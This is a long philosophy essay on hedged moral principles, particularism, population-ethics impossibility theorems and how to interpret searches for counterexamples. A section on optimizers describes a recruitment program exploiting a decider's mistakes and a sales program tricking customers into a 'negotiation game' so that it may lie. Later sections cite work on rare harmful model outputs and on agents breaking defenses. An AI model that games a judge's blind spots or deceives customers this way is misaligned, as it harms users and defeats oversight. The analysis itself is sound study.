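One innocent lie refutes "every lie is wrong" but not "other things equal, lying is wrong", because a defender can agree that the lie was innocent and call it an exception. To refute the hedged principle, a finder needs an innocent lie told when other things were equal. A large number of innocent lies is not enough. Väyrynen notes in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* that albino ravens do not falsify "ravens are black", and argues that a hedged principle against killing could explain which killings are wrong even if most killings were necessary self-defence.

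An exception can be evidence for a rule. According to *The Exception Proves the Rule* (Holton 2010), the saying appears to come from Cicero's defence of Lucius Cornelius Balbus, a man from Cadiz whose Roman citizenship was challenged in court. Some of Rome's treaties with other peoples barred them from citizenship, but its treaty with Cadiz did not. Cicero argued that these bans were exceptions, so the general policy must be to allow foreigners to become citizens. Holton adds that calling something an exception shows only that people accept the rule. In law, accepting a rule comes close to making it exist, but people can accept a moral principle that is false.

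### The charge of emptiness

If a defender may call any innocent lie an exception, the principle amounts to "lying is wrong, except when it isn't". Väyrynen shows that a carefully worded principle can easily have the same problem. Suppose the principle is that the fact that an act is a lie is always a reason against it, unless something prevents that fact from being a reason. This is true, but it doesn't help us find or explain the exceptions.

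Listing the exceptions would give the principle content, but Väyrynen doubts that a complete list would be short enough for anyone to learn. Even a complete list would not explain why those cases are exceptions, and an incomplete one might be a poor guide to the cases it left out.

### Holton's "That's it" clause

The philosopher Richard Holton first proposed his solution in 2002, in his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*. His example is killing, but the argument is the same for lying. Suppose a death-squad agent asks a father where his activist daughter is, and the father says she has left the country. Someone might argue:

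1. This is a lie.
2. If an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong.
3. That's it.
4. So this act is wrong.

"That's it" means that no further facts and moral principle supersede the ones in the argument. A second argument supersedes the first if it includes the same facts and at least one more, and its principle gives an incompatible verdict. Here the extra fact is that the agent wants to kill an innocent person, and the new principle permits lies that prevent this. Step 3 is therefore false, and the first argument fails even though it is valid. A third argument would supersede the second if, say, the father's lie sent the agent to another family's house.

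Holton accepts that people can always imagine a further fact that would overturn the verdict, but an imagined fact doesn't make step 3 false. If no such fact is actually true, the lie is wrong. He also argues that the clause isn't trivial, because people often reach mistaken moral conclusions by overlooking a relevant fact. He needs an open-ended clause because he doubts that any finite set of principles could settle every case.

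Holton acknowledges that his definitions are circular but thinks this does no harm. He explains "That's it" in terms of superseding, and superseding in terms of principles that contain "That's it". Gomes (2007), in *Princípios morais, argumentação e particularismo*, finds another circle, which he considers vicious. If an act is a lie but the "That's it" clause is not met, Gomes argues, one has to explain why by referring back to the principle that contains the clause. The clause is about which principles are true, but whether a principle is true depends partly on the clause.

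Gomes describes a repair by the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who would make the clause refer only to features of the situation and not to principles. He finds this promising, although he thinks it changes what Holton means by a principle. The repair removes the circle, but someone applying the clause to the father's lie still has to know which features are relevant.

### Väyrynen's normative basis

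Väyrynen first asks why an act's being a lie should count against it. He calls the answer the normative basis of the reason. His hedged principle is that an act's being a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the act has the property that makes lying count against acts. A lie without that property is a permissible exception. The same property therefore explains why some lies are objectionable and others are not.

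He illustrates this with two deliberately simple theories. On the trust theory, lying is wrong because it undermines useful practices such as taking people at their word. On the rights theory, it is wrong because the listener has a right to the truth.

In the board game Diplomacy, players lie to one another constantly, and the game is no fun if they don't. On the trust theory, these lies are exceptions as long as they do not damage trust outside the game. On the rights theory, they are exceptions because the players agreed to play a game they knew involved lying.

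Both theories also excuse the father. On the rights theory, the agent has no right to the information, given what he would do with it. The trust theory needs an extra step. If the father had to answer truthfully, anyone who set out to harm innocent people could create such a duty by asking for the information needed to do it. A practice that worked this way would hardly be beneficial, so the father does no harm by undermining it.

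The theories disagree about other lies. Suppose a dying man asks whether his estranged son has written, and a nurse says yes although no letter has come. If nobody finds out, the lie damages no one's trust, so on the trust theory it is an exception. On the rights theory, the man had a right to the truth, so the lie still counts against what the nurse did, even if her kindness outweighs it.

Väyrynen's principle does not specify its basis, so it does not identify any exceptions by itself. He accepts this because he is offering a form that rival moral theories can fill in. He adds that people can apply a hedged principle before they fully understand its basis. For example, someone may be sure that it is wrong to suppress debate about public policy without knowing whether free expression matters for healthy government or for personal autonomy. They can still judge clear cases reliably, though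 they may be less reliable in judging whether it is wrong to suppress Holocaust denial.

A particularist may object that lying has no single basis, because some lies betray trust and others take a decision away from the listener. Väyrynen answers a similar objection about promises by saying that one sentence can express two principles, each with its own basis. This is a good answer if people can tell the two kinds of lie apart in advance. But if a defender can announce a new kind of lie whenever a case counts against the principle, the answer becomes another way of emptying it of content.

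Väyrynen also allows the basis to have exceptions. For instance, a lie may undermine someone's autonomy and still not be objectionable, because that person deserves to be deceived. A defender who relies on this has to explain the exceptions to the basis as well as the exceptions to the principle.

### Lance and Little's privileged conditions

Mark Lance and Margaret Little compare moral principles to statements such as "fish eggs turn into fish". That statement can be true even if most fish eggs never become fish, because it describes what happens in certain privileged conditions, and other outcomes count as departures from those conditions. They hold that in privileged conditions, the fact that an act is a lie counts against it. According to Väyrynen, they see the game Diplomacy as a departure from those conditions because the players agreed to allow lies, and made this agreement in circumstances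 where lying had its usual significance.

Tsu (2009), in *How the Ceteris Paribus Principles of Morality Lie*, rejects the comparison. A biologist can keep fish eggs in a laboratory, away from predators and poison, and see how they develop, but nobody can isolate a lie from its speaker, motive, listener and consequences. There may therefore be no fact about what lying is like on its own. Tsu adds that if "privileged conditions" just means the conditions in which lying is wrong, the principle is trivially true.

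Lance and Little reply that people can recognize the right conditions through practical understanding. Someone who understands matches knows when they will light and does not waste them when they won't. Tsu answers that this skill does not show which conditions are privileged. People from a watery Atlantis could regard the Australian outback as an abnormal place where matches happen to light, and they would not waste matches either.

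Tsu is right that the skill does not settle which conditions deserve the label, but the skill matters more than the label for testing a principle. Someone who can say in advance which matches will light, or which lies are innocent, is making a claim with content.

### Default logic

Default logic is the study of rules that yield a conclusion unless something blocks it. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, uses it to compare two views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. On one view, principles are contributory, which means that they are claims about weight, like Ross's prima facie duties. On the other, they specify what someone ought to do but contain hedges. Knoks's examples are about promises, but the father's lie can be modeled with two similar rules:

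- Rule A: if an answer is a lie, do not give it.
- Rule B: if an answer will save a life, give it.

In the contributory model, both rules apply to the father, but B has more weight in his situation, so he ought to lie. In the hedged model, A contains the condition "unless the answer will save a life", so it doesn't apply to him.

Knoks proves that every contributory model has an equivalent hedged one. The conversion expands each rule's hedge to include the conditions that trigger any conflicting rule of equal or greater weight. Here it adds "unless the answer will save a life" to A. The two models then give the same account of what the father ought to do, what reasons he has and which of those reasons prevail.

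Diplomacy is harder for the contributory view, on which a player's lie is excused only if something outweighs the reason against it. Many people would say that nothing counts against the lie in the first place. Knoks makes this point about a promise extracted by threats, which gives no reason to keep it. Garrett Cullity, in his symposium with Holton, calls such considerations presumptive reasons, meaning they are reasons unless something undermines them. Knoks therefore builds a third model in which rules have both weights and hedges. If A contains the hedge "unless the players have agreed to lie", a Diplomacy player has no reason not to lie.

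Knoks says that his models are very simple and that it may be too early to conclude that the two views amount to the same thing. The models also assume that a ranking or a hedge already settles every conflict between rules, though settling those conflicts is the difficult part. The ranking can also vary between situations, so a defender who chooses it after hearing the judge's verdict on the father can make the model agree with either verdict.

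### A test of emptiness

Whether a hedge is empty depends on how its user fills it in. A hedge can be tested by checking whether it and the theory behind it settle which new cases are exceptions before anyone knows the verdicts on those cases.

The tester writes down the hedge and the theory. Someone who accepts the principle for the sake of argument then sorts a batch of new lies into exceptions and ordinary cases. Meanwhile, judges who have not seen the hedge decide which lies are wrong. A lie that the judges find innocent but the sorter marked as an ordinary case is an apparent counterexample, and the principle's defender may not reclassify it afterwards. The hedge is empty if the sorter has no basis for marking the cases, and it has too little content to test if two people sort them very differently.

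The batch can be small, because someone who sorted ten cases by tossing a coin would match the judges on all of them only once in 1,024 tries.

A hedge can pass this test even if it contains moral words. Väyrynen points out that people seldom disagree about a rule against torturing the innocent for no gain, while "no vehicles in the park" is famously disputable even though it contains no moral words. But the sorter must not decide whether a listener had a right to the truth by first deciding whether the lie was wrong.

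"Lying is wrong, except when it isn't" fails this test. Väyrynen's principle also fails on its own, but it can pass when combined with either of his theories. Holton's clause alone doesn't help the sorter either, because she would already have to know which further facts matter. Holton probably wouldn't mind, since he thinks principles are mainly for justifying a verdict and are of little use for discovering what is right. His clause can be false, so it isn't trivial, but it doesn't predict exceptions.

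### A hedged consent principle

The consent principle hedged with "other things equal" fails the test, because a sorter cannot tell which things have to be equal. Väyrynen's method is to ask why consent should make an act permissible.

One possible answer is that people usually agree to what is good for them. A case is then an exception if someone agrees to something that is bad for them. Another answer, used earlier to repair the principle, is that people are entitled to decide what happens to them. A case is then an exception if someone did not understand the act or could not refuse it.

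| Case | If consent matters because it serves people's interests | If consent matters because people are entitled to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon lies about the risks of an operation that the patient badly needs. | Not an exception | Exception |
| A climber who knows the risks joins a deadly expedition for very little reward. | Exception | Not an exception |
| A woman whose family punished her for wanting things gives a guest her ornament. | Exception if she is worse off without it | Not an exception |

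A sorter can fill in the table without asking whether anyone acted wrongly, so the hedge has content on either answer. The hedged principle can also be false. If consent matters because people are entitled to decide, the principle implies that the guest may take the ornament, since the woman understood her offer and could have kept the ornament. Pettigrew thinks taking it would be wrong. If he is right, the case is a counterexample to this hedged principle and not just an exception.

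A defender might reply that, because of the woman's upbringing, the decision was not really hers. This may be a better theory, but the defender arrived at it from the verdict on the ornament, and so now has to test it on other cases.

If the salvage firm lent the diver money so that he could not refuse the dive, he is an exception under the second answer. But if he owes the money to an unrelated bank, people who sort the cases carefully may disagree about whether he could have refused.

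### What an optimizer does with a hedge

Holton, Väyrynen and Knoks do not discuss optimizers, so what follows is an inference from their accounts. A hedge blocks the literal counterexample. Signatures alone no longer justify the methods of the program that recruited people for a dangerous drug trial. The designer also does not need separate clauses for risks hidden on page 38 and for loans, as long as someone recognizes that in both cases people did not understand the trial or could not refuse it.

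However, a person or program has to decide whether a case is an exception. The recruiter can now use any method that the decider does not class as an exception, and it will choose whichever gets the most signatures. Because the decider's ruling is now a proxy for whether the case really is an exception, optimization favors methods that exploit the decider's mistakes rather than the wording of the principle.

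Suppose the decider misses only 2% of forms that hide the risks. If the recruiter tries 200 versions of the misleading form and the decider's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

An optimizer can exploit a hedged permission, such as the consent principle, when whoever judges the case overlooks an exception, and a hedged prohibition when they grant one too easily. For example, a sales program that may lie only in games whose players have agreed to it could get customers to click a box accepting that the conversation is a "negotiation game" and then lie about the product. The exception is reasonable for the board game Diplomacy, but it gives the program an incentive to disguise sales as games.

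Courts face a similar problem. Holton asks what would stop judges from inventing exceptions at will if every legal rule, including the rules about making exceptions, contained a "That's it" clause. He answers that judges also have attitudes, independent of rules, about which distinctions are legitimate. Publishing their opinions gives them a further motive to behave as they claim to.

Lawyers still put effort into studying the judges. Holton quotes one who reports that firms with a large Supreme Court practice consult former clerks to as many current justices as possible. A lawyer who knows how a judge thinks may simply explain a good argument better, so this practice does not show that the justices decide wrongly. But an optimizer with equally good information about the decider would have no reason to favor good arguments over bad ones that worked.

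A designer can make doubt less useful to exploit by deciding in advance how to handle unclear cases. If the decider must reject any recruitment method she is unsure about, the program gains less by confusing her, but she will also reject some honest methods. Under a prohibition on lying, the cautious rule is to refuse the exception when in doubt. This harms people like the father if the decider cannot be sure who is at the door.

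## Whether any finitely stated principle can survive

A hedged principle relies on someone to recognize its exceptions. A designer who distrusts that person could instead try to write every exception into the principle. Under the consent principle, consent would make an act permissible unless someone was deceived, threatened, trapped by a loan, and so on. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could finish such a list, even in theory.

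### Two statements that survive trivially

"Do what is right" can't have a counterexample, because its verdict P(x) is by definition the correct verdict M(x). But it doesn't help anyone find out whether the salvage firm may send the indebted diver down.

A list pairing every possible situation with its correct verdict would also survive. Such a list exists in theory if situations that are alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, which most philosophers on both sides accept. Holton points out that the list would be infinite because there are infinitely many possible acts. He therefore asks whether a finite set of finitely long principles, combined with a non-moral description of any act, could yield every true verdict and no false ones.

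This wording still allows a list of verdicts, one for each case, if the case space is finite. Suppose a finder submits each case as a text of up to 1,000 characters, using 50 different symbols. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ possible texts, so the list would be finite, but it could not be written out in practice because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Neither particularists nor their opponents, known as generalists, count these statements as principles. Väyrynen explains in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that a principle must be informative and should mention only features that bear on the verdict. An exhaustive description of a right act includes irrelevant facts, such as whether it took place east of Hollywood. Many philosophers also expect a principle to help explain why acts are right or wrong. Reading half of the list would give someone no idea what the other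 half contained, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides agree it is not a principle.

### Why particularists expect principles to fail

Dancy's main argument starts from the idea that whether a consideration counts for or against an act depends on the context, as with the funny remark earlier. He calls this holism about reasons. Consent seems to be an example. It is usually a reason to go ahead, but deceit can cancel that reason, which makes deceit a "disabler". Consent also needs "enablers" to count as a reason, such as the person's being old enough to understand the question. Consent can even count against an act. If a gang forces a prisoner to say that he agrees to a beating, making him say it humiliates him further.

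Overall verdicts can also reverse more than once. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who are generalists, give an example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Someone breaks a promise, which seems wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, so it seems right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and it seems wrong again.

Holton calls the argument from such reversals the supersession argument. Someone can always imagine a further fact that would overturn a principle's verdict, and a principle amended to allow for that fact has the same problem.

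He concludes that no finite set of principles covers all of ethics, but he thinks each true verdict follows from some true principle. These claims are compatible, just as every whole number has a larger one even though no single number is larger than all the others.

Holton compares ethics with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods. Yet any single truth follows from some set of axioms, if only because we can add it as one. We do not conclude from this that arithmetic is arbitrary or impossible to learn, so Holton thinks we should hesitate to conclude that about ethics.

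The comparison makes Holton's view easier to understand but doesn't prove it. Gödel's method takes any suitable set of consistent axioms and constructs a truth that can't be proved from them. Nobody has a comparable method for constructing counterexamples to moral principles. The closest thing is Zagzebski's recipe, which applies only to definitions of knowledge.

The supersession argument also assumes that every principle leaves out some feature that could reverse its verdict. Utilitarians deny this. If the right act is whichever produces the most happiness, then promises and killings matter only through their effects on happiness, which the principle already counts. If it is wrong for the sheriff to hang an innocent man even when that produces the most happiness, the case would be an ordinary counterexample to utilitarianism, but it would not show that every other principle fails.

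### Why holism does not prove the conclusion

Holton himself says that holism is not enough to rule out a finite set of principles, and he illustrates this with a compost heap. The worms in it thrive at a certain level of acidity, so adding something alkaline helps them if the heap is too acidic and harms them if it is already too alkaline. Although the same material can be good or bad depending on the heap, a gardener can still work out the best conditions for the worms and derive a finite set of rules.

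In *Principled Ethics* (2006), McKeever and Ridge imagine a moral theory on which the pleasure an act would bring is a reason to do it if and only if the pleasure is not sadistic. On this theory, pain is always a reason against an act, and the right act is the one with the best balance of reason-giving pleasure over pain. Pleasure is then a reason in some cases and not in others, yet the theory takes only three sentences to state.

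A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the theory could give the same verdicts without holism by treating non-sadistic pleasure as a reason in every case. The reviewer suggests that particularists could avoid such examples by combining holism with the claim that there is no end to the features that might be reasons or enablers. Holton likewise relies on there being infinitely many moral considerations.

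A short rule might cover all moral considerations even if their number is unlimited and the effect of each depends on all the others. For example, a lamp can be wired so that it is off when all its switches are down, and flipping any switch changes whether it is on or off. The effect of flipping one switch depends on the positions of all the others, and an electrician can keep adding switches without limit. One short rule still covers every arrangement: the lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up. Particularists need to show that moral considerations follow no such rule, and a long list of considerations doesn't show this.

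Dancy replies that, if holism is true, it would be a "cosmic accident" for reasons to behave as principles require. Mathematics gives his suspicion some support, because there are more ways of marking infinitely many cases "permissible" or "wrong" than there are finite statements. If someone marked the cases at random, the result would almost certainly have no finite statement. But an infinite string of random digits would almost certainly have none either, and a short program can still print the digits of π indefinitely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, generalists answer that whether the fit between reasons and principles would be an accident depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure without malice, a principle linking the two is no accident.

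Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, raises a different problem. A utilitarian can say what it means for pleasure to count in favor of an act: it adds to a total, and the act with the highest total is right. Particularists deny that any finite rule determines which facts are reasons or how reasons combine into a verdict. Berker argues that these two denials together make it unclear what it means to call a fact a reason. He suggests that particularists might do better to state their view without relying on reasons. Holton's thesis can already be stated that way, because it concerns which verdicts follow from which descriptions.

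### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that moral terms must follow a pattern, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. The best explanation, on their view, is that wrong acts share a feature that the learner has grasped. That feature may be complicated, such as having at least one of several properties. But if wrong acts had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

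Tsu doubts that learning a word requires grasping a feature shared by everything the word covers. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds, which suggests that they had learned what typical birds are like. People also reason with defaults. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then drops the inference after hearing that Tweety is a penguin. A feature common to all birds would not explain the inference that Tweety flies, because not all birds fly.

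These replies weaken the argument but do not show that the pattern is missing. All birds share features such as feathers, even if people learn to recognize birds in some other way.

Tsu's other example is jade, a word people apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu regards "being jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial common feature that would not interest anyone trying to codify morality. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain what unites wrong acts. But "jade is jadeite or nephrite" is a finite definition that a jeweler can use, so a finite statement doesn't require a deeper unity.

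The philosopher John McDowell suggests that the acts a moral concept covers may share no pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. They may belong together only because people who share a way of life respond to them in the same way. Tsu illustrates this with an adult who dresses in colorful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as filial piety, while an outsider might watch several times without understanding it.

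### Patterns that nobody can state

Tsu credits the philosopher Jay Garfield with the objection that people could learn the pattern only if it were short and clear. If it were, somebody would probably have stated it by now. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that people can learn a pattern without being able to state it. Native speakers can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without knowing which rule it breaks, and a neural network can learn to read handwriting although nobody can write down a short rule that does the same.

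This is a good reply about learning, but it makes the conclusion less useful. If nobody can state the pattern, the argument gives no reason to expect a principle that people could write down and test.

The argument is also about J(x), because a learner comes to judge as the people around her do. Human brains are finite, so there is presumably some finite description of how they produce moral verdicts. This may be true even if McDowell is right, since the description could include the people as well as the acts they judge. But M(x) follows the same pattern only if people's verdicts are correct throughout the case space, including cases nobody has met. Disagreements among raters in the Counterexample Game suggest that human verdicts may also be less consistent than the argument assumes.

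McKeever and Ridge argue from moral knowledge instead. They begin with hedged principles, such as the principle that an act's being pleasant is a reason to do it unless something else about the situation explains why it is not. They then argue that a theorist could replace the hedge with a list of the things that would disable the reason. As Väyrynen explains the reasoning, both sides agree that people sometimes know that an act is wrong. If holism is true, such knowledge requires sensitivity to anything that might disable the reasons against the act. Human beings could not be sensitive to infinitely many possible disablers, so there must be finitely many.

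The argument may expect too much of knowledge. A driver can know that her car will start without checking for every possible fault, even if the list of faults is endless. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. If they are right, the considerations wise people rely on in ordinary life may not be enough for a principle to survive a finder that deliberately looks for unusual cases.

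### Three meanings of "finite"

Part of the disagreement comes from using "finite" for different things.

| What "finite" means | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short enough to state | A person can read the principle and apply it. | "Do not be cruel." |
| Statable in non-moral terms | A finite statement identifies the acts without words such as "cruel" or "fair". | The consent principle, with "consented" meaning said yes, signed or clicked |
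| Merely finite | Something finite determines every verdict, whether or not anyone can understand it. | The parameters of a trained neural network |

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine its answers. A trillion of them, written as five-digit numbers, would fill about two billion pages.

A principle's vocabulary matters because some particularists object only to principles that link non-moral facts to moral verdicts. They accept that justice always counts in an act's favor, although Dancy doubts even this. A principle against cruelty may therefore survive longer than one written in non-moral terms, but applying it requires someone to judge which acts are cruel.

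A network that judged every possible case correctly would refute Holton's thesis, since its parameters and the instructions for running it would be a finite set of statements that yields every verdict. It still wouldn't explain why acts are wrong, and it might not count as a principle by Väyrynen's standards. Philosophers' long record of refuted principles is much stronger evidence against short principles than against a set of statements two billion pages long, because philosophers have not tried to write or test anything like that.

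### Adding people with lives worth living

Population ethics compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Every ranking of populations must violate at least one of a small set of plausible conditions, so even an infinitely long principle could not satisfy them all.

Parfit set out the best-known version of the problem, the mere addition paradox, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Invented welfare scores can illustrate it, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it and 10 for an excellent life.

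| Outcome | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A+ | 100 at 10 and 100 at 4 | 1,400 | 7 |
| B | 200 at 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

A+ seems no worse than A, because the original people are just as well off and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because its total and average well-being are higher and everyone is equally well off. It seems to follow that B is better than A.

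The argument can then be repeated from B, adding 200 people at 3.2 and comparing the result with 400 people at 6.4. Each round doubles the population and reduces welfare by a fifth. After 20 rounds there are about 105 million people at a welfare of about 0.12, and the argument implies that this is better than 100 people with excellent lives. Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

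### One of Arrhenius's theorems

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that this is not just a problem with Parfit's example. One of the simpler theorems uses four conditions:

1. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
2. Dominance addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living are added, the result is at least as good as before.
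3. Inequality aversion: for any group at a high level of welfare, and any middle and low levels, there is some number of people at the low level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
4. Quality: there is some population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.

No ranking satisfies all four conditions. To see why, suppose that the excellent population in the quality condition is 100 people with a welfare of 10, and that a welfare of 1 or less counts as very low. The same reasoning works for an excellent population of any size.

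Suppose we raise the original 100 people from 10 to 11 and add people at 0.1. By dominance addition, the result is at least as good as the original population, however many people we add. By inequality aversion, there is some number of added people for which having everyone at 0.5 would be at least as good as this result. Say this number is 9,900, for a total of 10,000 people. By egalitarian dominance, 10,000 people at 1 are better than 10,000 at 0.5. So 10,000 people at 1 are better than the original 100 at 10, which contradicts the quality condition.

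Simple rankings show what giving up each condition involves.

| How the ranking works | Condition it violates | Unwelcome verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By total welfare | Quality | 2,000 people at 1 are better than 100 people at 10. |
| By average welfare | Dominance addition | 100 people at 10 are better than the same people at 11 with 100 others at 4. |
| By the welfare of the best-off person | Inequality aversion | One person at 11 and a million at 0.1 are better than the same people all at 10. |
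| All populations are equally good | Egalitarian dominance | 100 people at 10 are no better than 100 people at 1. |

Arrhenius proves a stronger theorem from weaker conditions in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). For instance, he replaces the quality condition with one that mainly rules out a more extreme trade, in which the huge population also includes people living in misery.

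### Rejecting a condition

The theorem doesn't show which condition is false. Any correct ranking must violate one of them, so a judge who insists on all four will reject every ranking, including any correct one. When her verdicts rule out every ranking, the tester has learned that the verdicts are inconsistent and has to decide which to give up.

Many specialists think it is reasonable to reject the quality condition. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (*Utilitas*, 2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they do not all agree that the conclusion is true.

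The statement allows theorists to consider rankings such as total welfare, but agreement among specialists doesn't prove that the quality condition is false. One reason to doubt the condition is that people struggle to imagine very large populations, much as they struggle to imagine the utility monster. Our judgments about the other conditions may be unreliable for the same reason, since inequality aversion can also involve enormous numbers.

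Rejecting dominance addition also creates problems. For example, ranking by average welfare implies that adding one person in misery at −10 to the original 100 people is better than adding 100 people at 4, because the average falls only to about 9.8 instead of 7. The philosopher Larry Temkin questions whether "better than" is transitive, that is, whether X must be better than Z if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. The proof fails without transitivity, but a ranking could then place B above A, C above B and A above C, so an optimizer would have no best option among the three.

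### Which principles the arguments reach

Arrhenius's theorems apply to any principle that ranks populations of different sizes, whatever its length or vocabulary, but not to the consent principle, which merely classifies certain acts as permissible.

Holism is a good reason to doubt short principles that attach a fixed verdict or weight to one familiar consideration. Examples are the consent principle and the claim that having promised to do something always counts in favor of doing it. The argument is much weaker against utilitarianism, which gives promises and consent no fixed weight of their own. Hedged principles can accommodate holism, and Holton accepts that many of them are true, denying only that a finite set of them settles every case.

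If Holton is right, even a network with a trillion parameters must get some possible case wrong, but nobody has proved this. The argument from learning suggests at most that human moral judgments follow some finite pattern, which might be far too long to write down. A designer might therefore have to choose between a readable consent principle that will probably fail somewhere and one she cannot check by reading.

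## Interpreting a search that finds no counterexample

A designer who cannot check a principle by reading it has to judge it by how it does in a search for counterexamples. Suppose she tests a repaired consent principle, under which an act is permissible if everyone it affects understood it, could have refused it and said yes. A finder proposes 10,000 cases, and the judge accepts none of them as counterexamples. There are at least five possible explanations for this result.

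The woman whose upbringing led her to offer a guest her ornament illustrates all five explanations. The principle permits the guest to take it, but Pettigrew thinks that would be wrong. If he is right, the search should have turned up a case like hers. The finder may never have proposed one, or the designer may have limited the case space to clinics and workplaces. The judge may have seen the case and approved of taking the ornament because the judge used only the principle's own criteria, which are what people understood and could refuse. Or someone may have reinterpreted "could have refused" so that it didn't apply to the woman, and reinterpreting the wording this way could protect the principle from almost any objection. If Pettigrew is wrong, the principle may be sound.

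| Explanation | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The finder is weak. | Run it on principles with known flaws, and run a different finder on this principle. |
| The case space is narrow. | Ask people who have not seen it to describe consent going wrong, and count how many of their cases fall outside it. |
| The judge shares the principle's blind spots. | Show the cases she rejected to judges who hold other moral views and have not seen the principle. |
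| The principle is too vague to fail. | Have two people apply it separately to the same cases, and see how often they disagree. |
| The principle is sound. | There is no direct test. This explanation becomes more likely as the tester rules out the others. |

### What random sampling shows

If the finder drew its cases at random and none was a counterexample, we can put an upper limit on how often the principle fails. If a fraction p of cases are counterexamples, the chance that n independent draws miss them all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So with 3,000 cases and no failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 0.1%. If the principle failed more often than that, a sample of this size would include a failure at least 95% of the time.

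This assumes that the judge recognizes every counterexample. The limit rises only to 0.11% if she recognizes 90% of them, but to 1% if she recognizes 10%. The sample provides no information about any kind of counterexample that she always misses.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the finder sampled. If the cases came from ordinary hospital consent forms, the limit does not cover a recruitment program that devises its own methods. Even for hospital forms, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million judged cases.

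Companies that test language models have a similar problem, because the public sends a model far more queries than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger sample is to produce a dangerous answer. A query may have a small chance of doing so even if it has produced only harmless answers so far. They estimate this chance for every query in the small sample, convert the ten highest values to a scale on which they should fall roughly on a line, and extend the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

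A tester could try the same forecast with a judge's wrongness ratings. If the highest ratings climb steadily as the sample grows, a larger sample will probably contain a case that passes the threshold. But the judge's errors are also concentrated among the highest ratings, so the tester may partly be forecasting her mistakes. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and their misuse forecasts assume that attackers do not adapt.

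*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method divides the path to a rare event into stages. If one case in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million, although no step is rarer than one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) similarly shifts sampling toward unfinished answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

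These methods search promising cases more heavily and correct for this when they estimate a probability. But Parulekar and Liu report that some earlier methods often estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, because they never find an input that triggers them. Their experiments used only small models, and nobody has shown that such methods work for moral cases.

### Calibrating a directed search with planted flaws

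An ordinary directed finder makes no such correction, so its failure to find a counterexample puts no limit on how often the principle fails. All 10,000 of its cases might be variations on deceit. The result shows only that a finder of this strength found no counterexample, so the tester has to measure the finder's strength.

A researcher can estimate how often her search detects flawed principles by running it on 20 principles she knows are unsound, made, for instance, by deleting an essential clause from each of 20 better ones. Suppose it finds counterexamples to 18 of them, an estimated detection rate of 90%. Suppose also that the principle she is testing had a 50% chance of being flawed before the search, and that a sound principle always survives. Out of 200 such principles, 100 would be flawed and 100 sound. The search would miss 10 of the flawed ones and pass all the sound ones, so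 10 of the 110 survivors, or about 9%, would be flawed.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance that a surviving principle is flawed |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| A sound principle survives only 60% of the time, because the judge accepts false counterexamples. | 14% |
| The search detects natural flaws only 30% of the time. | 41% |
| The principle had a 95% chance of being flawed before the search. | 66% |

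Twenty planted flaws are also too few for a precise estimate. Finding 18 of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so the 9% chance that the principle has a counterexample could be as high as 24% or as low as 1%. For a short principle about consent or promises, 95% is a more realistic starting probability than 50%, because philosophers have refuted so many such principles.

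Some evidence suggests that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on breaking defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a program mislabels them. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defenses from a self-study course, where the code is deliberately easy to analyze, but about one in eight of the 51 defenses taken from real research code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke fewer of the course defenses (13) but more of the real ones (11).

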